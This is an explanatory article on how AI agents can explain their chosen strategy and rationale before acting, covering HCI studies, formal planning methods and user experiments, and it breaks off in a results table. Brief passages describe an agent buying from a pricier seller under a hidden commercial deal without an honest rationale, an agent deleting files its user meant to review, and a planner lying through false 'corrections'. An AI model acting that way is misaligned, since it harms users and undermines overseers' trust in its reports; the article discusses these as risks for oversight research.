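# Explaining the planned strategy of autonomous AI agents before they act

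## What an agent can explain before it acts

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching the web, editing files or making bookings. Many agents work from a sentence or two of instruction, which leaves the method open. Before its first action, such an agent can tell the user which approach it has chosen and why, what it is assuming and which alternatives it passed over. Researchers in automated planning, human-computer interaction and, more recently, law are interested in these explanations, mainly because a user who reads one can still change the plan before the agent does something harder to undo, such as paying for a booking.

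An agent's *plan* is the steps it intends to take, in order. Its *strategy* is the overall approach that the plan carries out, chosen from several that could reach the goal. The *rationale* is the reasons given for the strategy, including its assumptions and the rejected alternatives. An *explanation before action* presents the strategy and its rationale while the user can still change them. Choosing a strategy usually involves a *trade-off*, where doing better on one aim, such as cost, means doing worse on another, such as punctuality.

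### One journey, three strategies

Suppose a user in Amsterdam tells an assistant to get her to a meeting in Milan on Thursday morning. Three options would get her there. A night train would arrive at 08:30 and cost €160. An early flight on Thursday would land at 08:10 and cost €120. A flight on Wednesday evening would cost €95, plus €140 for a hotel.

The fares, times and direct night train are invented. NL Times' *European Sleeper drops Amsterdam from Milan night train plan, adds Breda, Eindhoven* (2026) reports that the real operator decided to leave Amsterdam off the route. Seat 61's *By European Sleeper train Brussels to Milan* lists an 11:30 arrival from 13 December 2026, which is too late for a morning meeting.

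Say the agent settles on the Wednesday flight. A bare list of its actions would look like this:

1. Book the 18:30 flight from Amsterdam to Milan on Wednesday.
2. Book a hotel room in central Milan for Wednesday night.
3. Order a taxi from the airport to the hotel.
4. Enter the bookings in the user's calendar.

A strategy explanation for the same trip has different contents:

| Part | What the user reads |
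|---|---|
| Approach | Fly on Wednesday evening and sleep in Milan. |
| Reason | Arriving on time matters more than cost. If the evening flight fails, Thursday's early flight is still an option. |
| Assumptions | The meeting starts at 09:30, in person. Wednesday evening is free. Your employer pays for the hotel. |
| Rejected options | The early flight costs €115 less, but an hour's delay would make you late. The night train costs €75 less, but if it broke down nothing else would get you there on time. |
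| What would change the choice | A later meeting would favour the early flight. A wish to avoid flying would favour the night train. |

The row of rejected options is an everyday version of what planning researchers call a contrastive explanation, an answer to "why this and not that?"

The list is enough to catch a wrong date, a wrong city or a missing step. But suppose the meeting has moved to 14:00 and the agent has the old time. Every line still looks sensible because none mentions when the meeting starts. The user might realize that she no longer needs a hotel, but only if she wondered why the agent had picked the evening flight. The explanation shows her the old meeting time directly.

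The same goes for a wrong guess about her priorities. A freelancer who pays for her own travel may well prefer to save €115 and risk the delay, but the list doesn't show her that she had that choice. The agent can also rule out an option because of wrong information. If an outdated timetable showed the night train arriving at 10:30, the agent would discard the train, and the list of actions for the flight would not mention it.

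A user can sometimes tell from an agent's planned steps that it has misunderstood the request. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that mistakes a business trip for a holiday and books scenic flights with several layovers, a luxury resort far from the meeting and a few guided tours. A user who read that itinerary before the agent booked it would stop the agent.

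A bad reason is harder to catch when the planned steps look sensible. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a user who asks for a phonograph under $450. The agent buys one for $350 although another seller has the identical model for $300. It may have chosen the more expensive shop because that shop's stand against animal cruelty fits the values in the agent's training, or because the company behind the agent has a sales deal with the shop. The purchase follows the instruction, so a list of planned steps that included it would look fine. An honest rationale that named the cheaper seller would expose the problem, but an agent working under a hidden commercial instruction is unlikely to give one.

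### Showing a plan and justifying it

Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI listed twelve communication problems, drawing on earlier research and their own experience of building agents. They treat all twelve as problems of *common ground*, by which they mean a working alignment between user and agent about the goal and how to reach it. One of them, "What is the agent about to do?", directly concerns explanation before action.

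Their answer depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An agent should get permission before actions that use up resources, cannot be reversed, or might go against the user's preferences. For other actions it should perhaps just proceed, since constant reporting also does harm. They give an example of each failure. An agent clearing storage space deletes critical project files that its user had meant to review first. Another agent, running a user's social media accounts, reports so many drafts and schedule changes that the user misses the one important notice, that a post now coincides with a sensitive industry event.

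The hard part is therefore deciding how much detail to give, a question Bansal and colleagues leave open. They suggest that the right amount depends on what the user already expects, so a surprising step needs more explanation than a routine one. In the Milan case, the agent should mention the hotel but hardly needs to mention the calendar entry. Their possible solutions include letting the user inspect the plan through a dialogue, having the agent estimate what would surprise the user, and displaying the plan for explicit approval. Coding products now offer the last of these as a plan mode, in which the agent may read and research but may not change anything until the user approves a written plan.

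Most of this concerns showing a plan. Why the agent prefers that plan comes up mainly through a reference to the automated planning literature. Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, explicitly contrast their proposal with earlier work by Lee, Admoni and Simmons, in which an agent or robot visually demonstrates its plan before starting, without justifying it, so that the user can propose a different one. Desai and Riedl use the term *ex ante* explanation for justifying an action that the agent intends to take.

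One paper gives the example of an urgent document that must reach an office by nine the next morning. The agent picks the most expensive courier, and the user gets a message saying that it cost $150. If the agent had shown the courier and the price beforehand, the user could have objected. If it had also explained that it chose this courier because the request was urgent and set no price limit, the user would have known what to fix in this instruction and the next one. Human agents similarly check with the person they represent when the limits of their authority are unclear. The paper argues by analogy and has no user study to support its proposal, but it does identify how a justification helps the user see which part of the instruction produced the choice.

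Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, reach a similar view from communication research. They argue that explaining planned actions helps most before execution, when users can check assumptions and see whether the system has interpreted their intent correctly, and that it matters most where poor execution would have serious consequences. They add that a model may be unable to predict which uncertainties it will encounter, so some can only come up during or after the work. The assumptions row in the Milan table can therefore include only the assumptions the agent has identified.

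### Reports, questions and reasoning text

An explanation before action differs from the report an agent gives afterwards. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) presents a method for turning the log of what an agent did into a structured report that an auditor can check, and then into a readable account for ordinary users. Such an account can be tested against the log. An explanation given before the agent acts has no log to be tested against, but it lets the reader intervene. The reader of a later report can at best cancel, complain or give better instructions next time.

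Desai and Riedl point out that an agent could explain itself during planning, between planning and execution, after some or all of its actions, or at the very end. If the agent explains the steps it has already taken halfway through a long task, that explanation still comes before the remaining steps.

A clarifying question also differs from an explanation because it asks the user for information rather than supplying it. An agent could ask "When does your meeting start?" or include "This plan assumes a 09:30 start" in its explanation, and either could catch a wrong meeting time. The question requires an answer from every user, including those whose meeting is at 09:30. The stated assumption takes only a moment to read, but it fails if the user skims it.

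Bansal and colleagues give the example of a request for the top papers by "Peter Clark", a name that many authors share. The agent can ask which one the user means, or it can pick the Peter Clark in the user's own field. If it picks, telling the user beforehand lets them correct the guess. By contrast, a confirmation box such as "Book this flight?" gets the user's permission without giving them any reason to grant it.

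Many language models produce text, often called a chain of thought, while working through a problem. It appears before the action and frequently contains reasons, so it can look like an explanation of the plan. Desai and Riedl say that reading it may help a user find an error, but they warn that it is not guaranteed to reflect the process that generates the model's words and actions. It is also seldom organized for a reader. Jang and Sundar similarly argue that the running display of steps in ChatGPT's agent mode is too long for users to review and may therefore discourage the oversight it should support.

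A polished strategy explanation is not necessarily more faithful than the agent's raw reasoning. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for describing what agents can do, ranks transparency in tiers. It puts an agent's statement of why it preferred one app to another on a lower tier than inspecting the agent's components to expose its internal processing. A strategy explanation belongs on the lower tier, but it is still a commitment to the user that anyone can later compare with what the agent did.

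### What studies measure

Studies of explanations measure four main outcomes, and a finding about one is often weak evidence about the others. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports a similar grouping.

*Comprehension* is what a user can correctly say or predict about the agent's strategy. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) recommends testing it with prediction tasks and asking people to rate their confidence and justify their predictions. For example, the Milan traveller might have to predict what the agent would do if the evening flight sold out.

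*Satisfaction*, as the same paper defines it, is the degree to which users feel that they understand. *Calibrated trust* means trusting a plan when it is good and distrusting it when it is flawed. Hoffman and colleagues point out that people usually hold a mixture of trust and mistrust, each partly justified and partly not, so a high average on a trust questionnaire is little evidence of calibrated trust. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) concludes that an explanation should raise trust only where it is warranted. *Task success* is whether the outcome is right, which here means that the traveller reaches the meeting room on time and within her constraints.

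An experiment in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) illustrates the gap between satisfaction and comprehension. In it, 189 people in the United States picked the best ages for hypothetical people to claim their Social Security pensions. In ten practice scenarios, everyone saw the right answer after choosing. One group also read an informative explanation (this person has a long lifespan, so should file later for larger monthly payments), another read an empty one that only restated known facts, and the rest read none. All participants then completed ten test scenarios without help.

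On the test, participants who read informative explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for those who read empty explanations and 2.87 for those who read none. The informative group did clearly better than the empty-explanation group. Its advantage over the group with no explanations was statistically significant for the bonus money participants earned but not for the size of their errors. Participants who read empty explanations were as satisfied with the AI agent as those who read informative ones.

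This advice was about pensions and came after each practice decision, so the results are not direct evidence about explaining plans. They do show that people can like an explanation without learning anything from it. Satisfaction with the practice session was associated with better scores, but satisfaction with the agent was not.

People overestimate how well they understand complex systems. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites work in which simplified explanations add to this overconfidence, and notes that the cause can be what an explanation omits as well as the reader. Good performance doesn't prove understanding either. Hoffman and colleagues cite research on a simulated industrial process in which operators could do well while their understanding remained limited or even wrong.

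Other factors also weaken the link between trust and success. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* notes, from older research on automation, that an agent's harmless mistake can lower trust without affecting the result. Misplaced trust is more worrying for anyone approving plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using language-model agents for everyday tasks, found that plans that merely seem plausible can easily mislead users into trusting them. And a traveller who knows her plan is bad may still miss her meeting if the product gives her no way to change it.

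### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers in formal theory start with a mathematical description of a task, sometimes including what the user believes about it, and derive what an explanation must contain to show that the chosen plan is better than the alternatives. They can prove that an explanation is correct and complete relative to that description, but they can't prove that a user would read or understand it.

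In controlled experiments, researchers give different explanations to comparable groups of people, so they can show that an explanation caused a change in comprehension, satisfaction, trust or success. The weakness of these experiments is that participants often work on hypothetical tasks where a mistake costs them, at worst, a small bonus.

Studies of products in use observe people whose own money, files and deadlines are at stake. They can show how often users read a plan, edit it or approve it with little scrutiny. They are much less useful for identifying causes, because people who read plans carefully may also write better instructions and take on different work.

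Tests of the agents themselves compare the declared strategy with the actions that follow. They measure *plan adherence*, the degree to which the actions carry out the declared plan, which studies of human readers cannot measure. Understanding and approving a plan to book a Wednesday flight doesn't help a user if the agent then books a Thursday one.

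## Formal accounts of why a plan was chosen

Automated planning is the branch of AI that builds *planners*, programs that search for a series of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. A planner works from a written *model* of the task, which describes the facts that hold at the start, the goal, and every available action. Each action has preconditions (what must be true before it can happen), effects (what it makes true or false) and usually a cost or duration. A plan is *valid* if it reaches the goal according to the model, and a valid plan is *optimal* if no other valid plan has a lower cost. Researchers often write these models in a standard notation called PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language.

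An explicit model makes plans easier to explain because a program can alter one line of the model, rerun the planner and compare the new plan with the old one.

### Asking why, then replanning

In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) argue that people who ask for an explanation want knowledge that they think the system has and they lack. As an example, they say that "Because it got me closer to the goal" is a poor answer to "Why did you do that?", since it is true of almost any step in a sensible plan. They list six questions that a planner should be able to answer. Four of these can come up before the agent acts. The other two, why the agent needs to replan now and why it doesn't, concern a plan already under way.

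| Question | What a useful answer contains |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | The later action or goal that depends on this step. If the user had another step in mind, a comparison with it. |
| Why didn't you do something else? | Evidence that the alternative makes the plan fail, or leads to a plan that is no better. |
| Why is your plan cheaper, safer or more efficient than mine? | A comparison on the measure the user asked about, which may differ from the one the planner used. |
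| Why can't you do that? | The precondition that doesn't hold, or an argument that the action would put the goal out of reach. |

Fox and colleagues propose answering the "why not" questions by having the planner follow its own plan up to the point where the user disagrees, insert the user's action, plan again from there and compare the results. However, the planner may undo the user's action and return to its original plan. Preventing it from revisiting the earlier situation doesn't fully solve this, because it can rejoin the old plan a few steps later. In that case, the explanation can at least show how much worse the detour makes the plan.

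Fox and colleagues try the idea on a standard test problem with two rovers. In the original plan, Rover 0 samples a rock while Rover 1 takes a photograph and collects soil, and the mission lasts 53 time units. A user asks why Rover 1 didn't sample the rock. To answer, they remove Rover 0's sampling action from the model and run the planner again. The new plan lasts 63 units, so they can tell the user that having Rover 1 sample the rock is slower.

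But in the new plan Rover 1 does all the work, and the user may well ask why. When the researchers require Rover 0 to do something, the planner adds a pointless drive. When they require it to do something that achieves a goal, the planner finds no plan. Replanning showed what happens when Rover 0 has to be used, but the researchers had to look at the problem description to find out that Rover 0 can't reach the soil and doesn't carry the right camera for the photograph.

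*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) turned this approach into a general method. The researchers first showed 15 people plans for three tasks the participants understood well, and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 began with "why", and 151 fitted one of seven contrastive forms. The most common form, with 75 examples, was "Why is this action in the plan, rather than not being there?" Fifteen people are too few to show how often other users would ask each question, but their questions gave the researchers a realistic set to work on.

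One method turns the user's question into a constraint on plans, φ. Every plan for the restricted model, Π × φ, is a plan for the original model, Π, that also satisfies φ. To answer "Why isn't action *a* in the plan?", a program adds a new fact, "*a* has happened", to the effects of that action and to the goal. An ordinary planner can then solve the restricted model, since the question is already encoded in it. The user compares the new plan with the original and can add another constraint.

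In an example from Krarup and colleagues, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, move two pallets in 20.003 time units. Tom passes the shelf where the second pallet stands, so a user asks why Tom doesn't load it. When the planner must include that action, the plan takes 23.502 units. If the user instead asks why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4, the planner adds that action and then continues as before, which satisfies the constraint but gives the user no useful information. Krarup and colleagues therefore add a stricter constraint, which requires the user's action to contribute to one of the goals.

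The comparison is only as reliable as the planner. Many planners return a valid plan without proving that it is the best one, so the user's constraint sometimes leads to a better plan than the original. This helps the user, but it means that the original plan had no sound justification. If the planner finds no plan under the constraint, it may simply have run out of time. The method also does not measure whether the comparison left the user persuaded, confused or determined to use her own plan.

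The more recent *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) extends the same kind of plan comparison to tasks in which some quantities change continuously, following differential equations. It presents a web tool that makes these comparisons.

### Correcting the user's picture of the task

A user who learns that her idea would take longer may still not know why. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argue that users and agents often disagree because they have different models of the task. They call earlier plan explanation a "soliloquy" because the planner justified its decisions in terms of its own model, whether or not the listener shared it. In *model reconciliation*, the agent corrects the parts of the user's model that make the agent's plan look wrong.

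Let Mᴬ be the agent's model and Mᵁ the user's. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and is infinite if π fails in M. B(M) is the cost of the best plan in M.

- The agent's plan is optimal in its own model: C(π, Mᴬ) = B(Mᴬ).
- The user sees a better one: C(π, Mᵁ) > B(Mᵁ).
- An explanation is a set of corrections to Mᵁ, all of which agree with Mᴬ. The result is an updated user model, M′.
- The explanation is *complete* if the plan is optimal in the updated model: C(π, M′) = B(M′).
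- A *minimally complete* explanation is a complete one with the fewest corrections.

In the Milan example, suppose the agent adds €150 to the early flight's fare for the risk of missing the meeting, €100 to the night train's and nothing to the Wednesday flight's. The user hasn't thought about delays, and she believes the hotel costs €160 when it costs €140.

| Option | Agent's model | User's model | User's model after two corrections |
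|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday flight and hotel | 95 + 140 = €235 | 95 + 160 = €255 | €255 |
| Early flight on Thursday | 120 + 150 = €270 | €120 | 120 + 150 = €270 |
| Night train | 160 + 100 = €260 | €160 | 160 + 100 = €260 |

The two models differ in three figures. If the agent mentions only the risk of the early flight, the night train becomes the user's best option at €160. If it mentions only the risk of the train, she still prefers the early flight at €120. If it mentions both, the Wednesday flight becomes her cheapest option at €255. No single correction or other pair has this result, so the minimally complete explanation consists of the two risks. It leaves out the hotel price because that doesn't affect the choice, although she will then expect a bill €20 too high.

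An explanation that leaves things out can also fail when the user learns more. In an example from Chakraborti and colleagues, a robot called Fetch must tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch. Its plan for moving a block is to pick the block up, tuck, drive and put the block down. A user who doesn't know about the balance problem thinks tucking is a wasted step. The shortest explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm. But if she then learns that driving also requires crouching, the plan looks wrong again, because she sees no crouching step in it.

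To prevent this, they define a *monotonic* explanation, which still holds whatever else the user learns about the agent's model. For Fetch, the monotonic explanation is that driving requires crouching and that tucking makes the robot crouch. Monotonic explanations are never shorter than minimally complete ones, and in most of the researchers' tests they took much longer to compute.

Those tests used simulated users, created by deleting random parts of the planner's model. With ten differences between the two models, a complete explanation needed two or three corrections in a block-stacking task and one or two in a rover task. In a logistics task with five differences, however, the exact method needed four or five corrections, so it could leave out at most one. The search also slowed sharply as the number of differences grew. On one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences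 and nearly two hours with ten.

The theory makes the strong assumptions that the agent has a copy of the user's model, which Krarup and colleagues' method doesn't require, and that the user can work out the best plan as well as the planner can. The explanation with the fewest corrections may also not be the best. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that a task can have several minimal explanations, and cites a study in which people valued theoretically equivalent explanations differently.

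Chakraborti and colleagues note that a planner could lie to the user if its corrections did not have to agree with its own model. In the Milan case, a lie would even be shorter than the truth. The agent could tell the user that her meeting had moved to 08:00, and this single "correction" would rule out both the early flight and the night train.

### Goals, beliefs and dry runs

Another approach is to design agents that store the information needed to explain their actions. A *belief-desire-intention* agent stores statements about the world (its beliefs), its long-term goals (its desires) and the goals it is currently pursuing (its intentions). Programmers write a library of plans in advance, with conditions for using each one, and the agent chooses among them based on its beliefs and goals. To explain an action, a program can look up the beliefs and goals that led to it.

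Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, give the example of a boy who opens a window. His action can be explained by a belief (he thought someone was outside) or a goal (he wanted to see who it was). The main attraction of this approach is that people explain their own behaviour in much the same way. For the Milan trip, the agent could cite its belief that the meeting starts at 09:30 or its goal of getting the user there on time.

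Even a simple action can have many reasons behind it. In an example that Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses, an agent can get poor free coffee from a kitchen, decent free coffee from the office of a colleague called Ann, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, so the agent fetches its own card and goes there. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" contains six items:

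- The agent wanted kitchen coffee.
- Its own card was available.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred using its own card to borrowing one.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

Winikoff's method arranges the agent's goals and options in a tree. When a user asks why the agent took one action rather than another, the method removes the reasons that apply equally to both. If the question is why the agent took its own card rather than a colleague's, the remaining reasons are that its own card was available and that the agent preferred to use it. The method drops Ann's absence, which helps explain why the agent went to the kitchen but not whose card it used. Winikoff also tested such answers on people, with mixed results.

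If several options were available, the basic method reports that the agent preferred the one it took. "It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee" therefore does little more than restate the choice. To show a user whether price or distance decided the choice, the model must record how the options differ on both. Winikoff says that designers can add this information to the tree.

An agent's stored beliefs and goals are enough to explain what it has done, but there is no record of an action it would refuse to take. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose a *dry run* for questions about such actions. Their example is a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store, measures radiation and must keep a set distance from the storage drums. To check that the rover will follow the safety rules, a nuclear inspector asks,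 "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?", a point too close to a drum.

The part that writes explanations passes the instruction "go to Waypoint X" to the part that makes decisions, which looks for a suitable plan and checks its conditions as it would for a real instruction. The plan fails, and the decision-making part reports the condition that blocked it. The inspector then reads that, according to the rover's map, the waypoint is closer to a drum than the rules allow. To make this possible, the architecture sends a copy of all sensor readings and decisions to one central component.

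An inspector could put many such questions to the software in a simulation before anyone connects it to a real robot. But the answers would depend on the rover's beliefs at the time. A rover whose map put a drum in the wrong place could pass the dry run and still drive too close to the drum. Dry runs also cover only the instructions the inspector thinks of. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest combining the architecture with formal verification, in which a program checks the agent's decisions exhaustively against a stated rule. Their paper describes a design they had not yet built, and they expect existing agents would need changes before they could do dry runs.

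### How much detail to give

A specialist and a newcomer may need different explanations of the same plan. Chakraborti and colleagues compare this to the way doctors tell patients less than they tell other doctors. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) formalizes the idea by treating a less expert user's model as an *abstraction* of the agent's, meaning the same model with some facts removed.

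In one example, a rover plans to return to its base and recharge before it samples a rock. The operator asks why it doesn't drive straight to the rock. Sampling requires a battery level above 75 per cent, but her picture of the task doesn't include the battery, so her shorter plan appears to work. This is typical of abstraction, because a simplified model contains a counterpart of every plan that works in the full model but also allows plans that would fail in reality.

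The agent doesn't know exactly what the operator knows, so it considers a range of possible user models, from the full model to the simplest, removing one more fact at each step. Her question narrows the range, because her plan only works in models without the 75 per cent rule. The agent then looks for the smallest set of facts that would make her plan fail even when added to the simplest models. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that an explanation that works for a simpler model also works for the more detailed models it was derived from, so the agent can answer without identifying her exact model.

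Here the agent only has to tell her about the 75 per cent rule. It can leave out the rover's storage capacity and the battery requirements of other actions, even if she doesn't know those either. In a related example, a rover explains to an ordinary operator that it needs a new battery pack to observe a sandstorm continuously for 30 minutes. The engineer who designed its decision-making software may need only the number of the battery pack on board.

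This method shows that the user's suggestion would fail, but not that the agent's plan is the best available. It also assumes that her understanding is incomplete rather than wrong, so it would not handle the traveller who has the wrong hotel price. Deciding whether an explanation of a given length exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. However, the researchers found explanations efficiently on a range of standard problems.

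A user may also know all the relevant facts but be unable to follow the reasoning, as when a timetable has too many combinations to check by hand. In *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati address this by simplifying the model behind the explanation. This relaxes the original model reconciliation theory's assumption that users reason as well as planners do.

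### Agents without an explicit model

The guarantees of these methods hold only relative to the planner's model, which may be wrong. If a Milan meeting has moved from 09:30 to 14:00 but the agent still has the old time, model reconciliation would wrongly change the user's understanding to 09:30, because it treats the agent's model as the right one. The user would need a way to correct the agent.

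The theory also requires an explicit model of the actions, their preconditions and what makes one plan better than another. An agent built on a language model usually has no such model. It can describe the night train and give reasons for rejecting it, but there is no Mᴬ to check those reasons against and no cost function to show that the Wednesday flight is optimal. If asked to plan again with the night train included, the agent would produce another plan, but it might not weigh cost and punctuality as it did the first time.

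The theory also doesn't cover some conventional planners. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that plan explanations, "why not" questions and model reconciliation depend on separate, labelled actions and states. These methods don't apply to the paper's planner, which handles continuous movement with uncertain outcomes.

One way to bring language models within the theory is to have them write the planning model. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025), a survey of this approach, considers it more promising than having language models plan directly, because a conventional planner can then produce a plan that a program can verify. For the Milan trip, the language model would turn the user's request into fares, arrival times and a goal, and a planner would use them to produce the plan. All the methods above would then apply.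 The survey leaves open how accurately such a model can represent what the user wants. The model could still contain a wrong meeting time, but the error would be written down where a user or a program could find it.

An explanation drawn from the formal model describes how the system chose the trip if the planner used that model to choose it. If the language model picked the trip first and wrote the formal model afterwards, the explanation shows only that the choice can be justified.

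Other researchers keep the formal planner and use language models to talk to the user. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model identifies what kind of question the user has asked and which goals it concerns. A formal program then computes which goals conflict, and another language model puts the answer into everyday words. A parent who asks how to find time to cook dinner might learn that it would mean skipping the children's sports match.

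The formal guarantee covers the formal program's answer, but not the interpretation of the question or the everyday wording of the reply. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions from their user study and found that the system had correctly identified the type and subject of 91. In most of the failures, it asked for clarification unnecessarily or failed to use the formal program before answering. They did not measure whether the everyday wording was faithful to the formal answer. The 66 people who used this system scored an average of 20.8 out of 27 on the planning task, against 20.5 for the 65 who chose questions from a fixed menu, a difference that was not statistically significant.

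The same gap appears in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026), where a formal method compares two plans and a language model rewrites the comparison. The model is told to make the text shorter and easier while keeping its meaning, but this instruction doesn't guarantee that the meaning is kept. A shortened comparison can lose the condition that made it true.

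Agents seldom have a copy of the user's model, and language models can also help with this problem. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm designed for people with severe motor impairments. When the user asks why the robot can't pick up the "greenish cup", a language model matches the phrase to an entry in the robot's records, such as "green_mug". It then checks whether the robot knows this kind of object, whether the action is possible, whether the robot has located the object and whether a precondition is missing. The question shows what the user expects, so the system only has to find where the robot's records differ from that expectation.

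The user can then dispute the explanation. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, she can reply that it is closed, and the system changes its record. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar exchange, in which either side may be wrong and both can update their models through conversation. This kind of exchange would let the traveller with the 14:00 meeting correct the agent's mistake.

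Besch and colleagues ran 40 test cases three times each on a simulated copy of their robot, and one author and a language model judged the answers. The system was right every time about objects the robot had failed to locate, and 79 per cent of the time about missing preconditions. Many of the errors came from obscure labels, such as a kitchen cabinet stored under its IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes took for a bag. Adding a glossary raised the score to 92 per cent. The same language model did considerably worse in every test when given only the camera image and general information about the robot, so much of the system's accuracy depended on the robot's explicit records. The system explains why a single action is unavailable, and the researchers leave explanations of why a longer plan is optimal to future work. They have not yet tested the system with users.

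## Experiments on choosing among several valid strategies

A planner can prove that its plan is the best according to its own model, but that model depends on assumptions about how much each aim matters, and the user may disagree with them. The Milan traveller could reach her meeting by any of the three trips. Before she approves the Wednesday flight, she needs to know how the agent weighed money against punctuality and whether she agrees. Several research groups have developed explanations for choices like this and tested them on people, usually by assigning participants a set of priorities and scoring their decisions.

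### What the alternative would cost

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, designed explanations for a mobile robot that drives through a building. The robot aims to arrive quickly, avoid collisions and avoid disturbing people. At full speed it may hit obstacles, and it disturbs people more in private areas than in public ones. The most direct route can therefore be the fastest but also the worst for avoiding collisions and disturbance.

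The robot's planner uses a *Markov decision process*, a model in which an action can have several outcomes, each with a known probability. The cost of taking action *a* in situation *s* is a weighted sum:

C(s, a) = k₁Q₁(s, a) + k₂Q₂(s, a) + … + kₙQₙ(s, a)

Each Q measures how much the action adds to something undesirable, such as travel time or expected collisions. The weights k are all positive and represent the priorities. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest expected weighted total.

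To explain the plan, a program also works out the expected total for each measure separately. For a plan π, the total of measure i from situation s onwards is:

Jᵢ(s) = Qᵢ(s, π(s)) + Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) Jᵢ(s′)

This is the amount the next action adds, plus the average of what follows, weighted by the probability P of each situation s′ the action could lead to. The robot can then report a travel time of 10 minutes or 0.8 expected collisions. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so a total would mean nothing to a user. The robot instead reports, for example, that it will be non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two.

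The weights matter when several plans are good at different things. A plan is *Pareto-optimal* if every plan that is better on one aim is worse on another. All three Milan trips are Pareto-optimal if the two aims are saving money and avoiding the risk of arriving late. The table uses the same fares and risk allowances as before.

| Option | Money | Risk allowance | Total with full weight on risk | Total with half weight on risk |
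|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday flight and hotel | €235 | €0 | €235 | €235 |
| Early flight on Thursday | €120 | €150 | €270 | €195 |
| Night train | €160 | €100 | €260 | €210 |

An agent that gives risk its full weight picks the Wednesday flight, and one that gives it half the weight picks the early flight, even though neither has made a mistake about fares or timetables.

Sukkerd and colleagues look for one alternative per aim, in four steps:

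1. Take the chosen plan's value on that aim and require an improvement of a certain size.
2. Keep the weights on the other aims, but make the weight on this aim very small.
3. Search for the plan with the lowest cost that meets the requirement.
4. If no plan improves on this aim, tell the user that the chosen plan already has the best possible value.

For the Milan trip, suppose the agent looks for an alternative that saves at least €10. Both the night train and the early flight qualify, and the search returns the train because it is less risky. If the required saving is €100, only the early flight qualifies. No alternative is more punctual than the Wednesday flight, so the agent would tell her that.

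This search can find options that the agent would never choose. The early flight has a lower total than the train whenever the weight on risk is below 80 per cent of its full value, and the Wednesday flight has a lower total than the train whenever the weight is above 75 per cent. At least one flight therefore beats the train at every weight. An agent that looked for alternatives only by changing its weights would never mention the train, although the traveller might like it as a compromise.

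The size of the required improvement is a matter of judgement. If it is tiny, the alternative may be almost identical to the chosen plan, and the user may learn nothing from it. If it is too large, there may be no plan that achieves it. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore treat the requirement as a target that the search can miss at a penalty, provided the alternative is still an improvement. They don't specify how to set the target, but suggest it could come from the user's question.

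The robot presents each alternative in a fixed sentence pattern. It names another route, says how much better that route would be on one aim and how much worse on others, and then states that the gain isn't worth the loss. The Milan agent might write, "You could save €75 by taking the night train, but a breakdown would make you miss the meeting. I decided that the saving wasn't worth the risk." The last sentence gives the user a judgement to disagree with but doesn't justify it, since the weights were in the model before planning began.

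### Judging a robot's route

Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and excluded seven who gave invalid answers to questions that checked their understanding of the task. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel time, and had to treat them as their own priorities. The robot then proposed a route in each of three scenarios, and the participant judged whether it was the best available at those prices. The robot had used the participant's priorities in half of the scenarios and different ones in the rest.

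All 99 participants saw the route on a map, with its estimated travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. Only the 50 in the explanation group also saw one to three alternative routes, with the gains and losses of each.

The 99 participants made 297 judgements. The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times as high with explanations as without them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). The odds when the robot's priorities differed from the participant's were 0.36 times the odds when they matched.

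The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times as high for people with explanations as for those without. The paper describes these people as 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but the figure applies only to odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The statistical model's coefficients can be converted into probabilities for a typical participant and question. With matching priorities and an explanation, for example, the log-odds are 0.75 + 1.34 = 2.09, which gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−2.09), or about 0.89.

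| Robot's priorities | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
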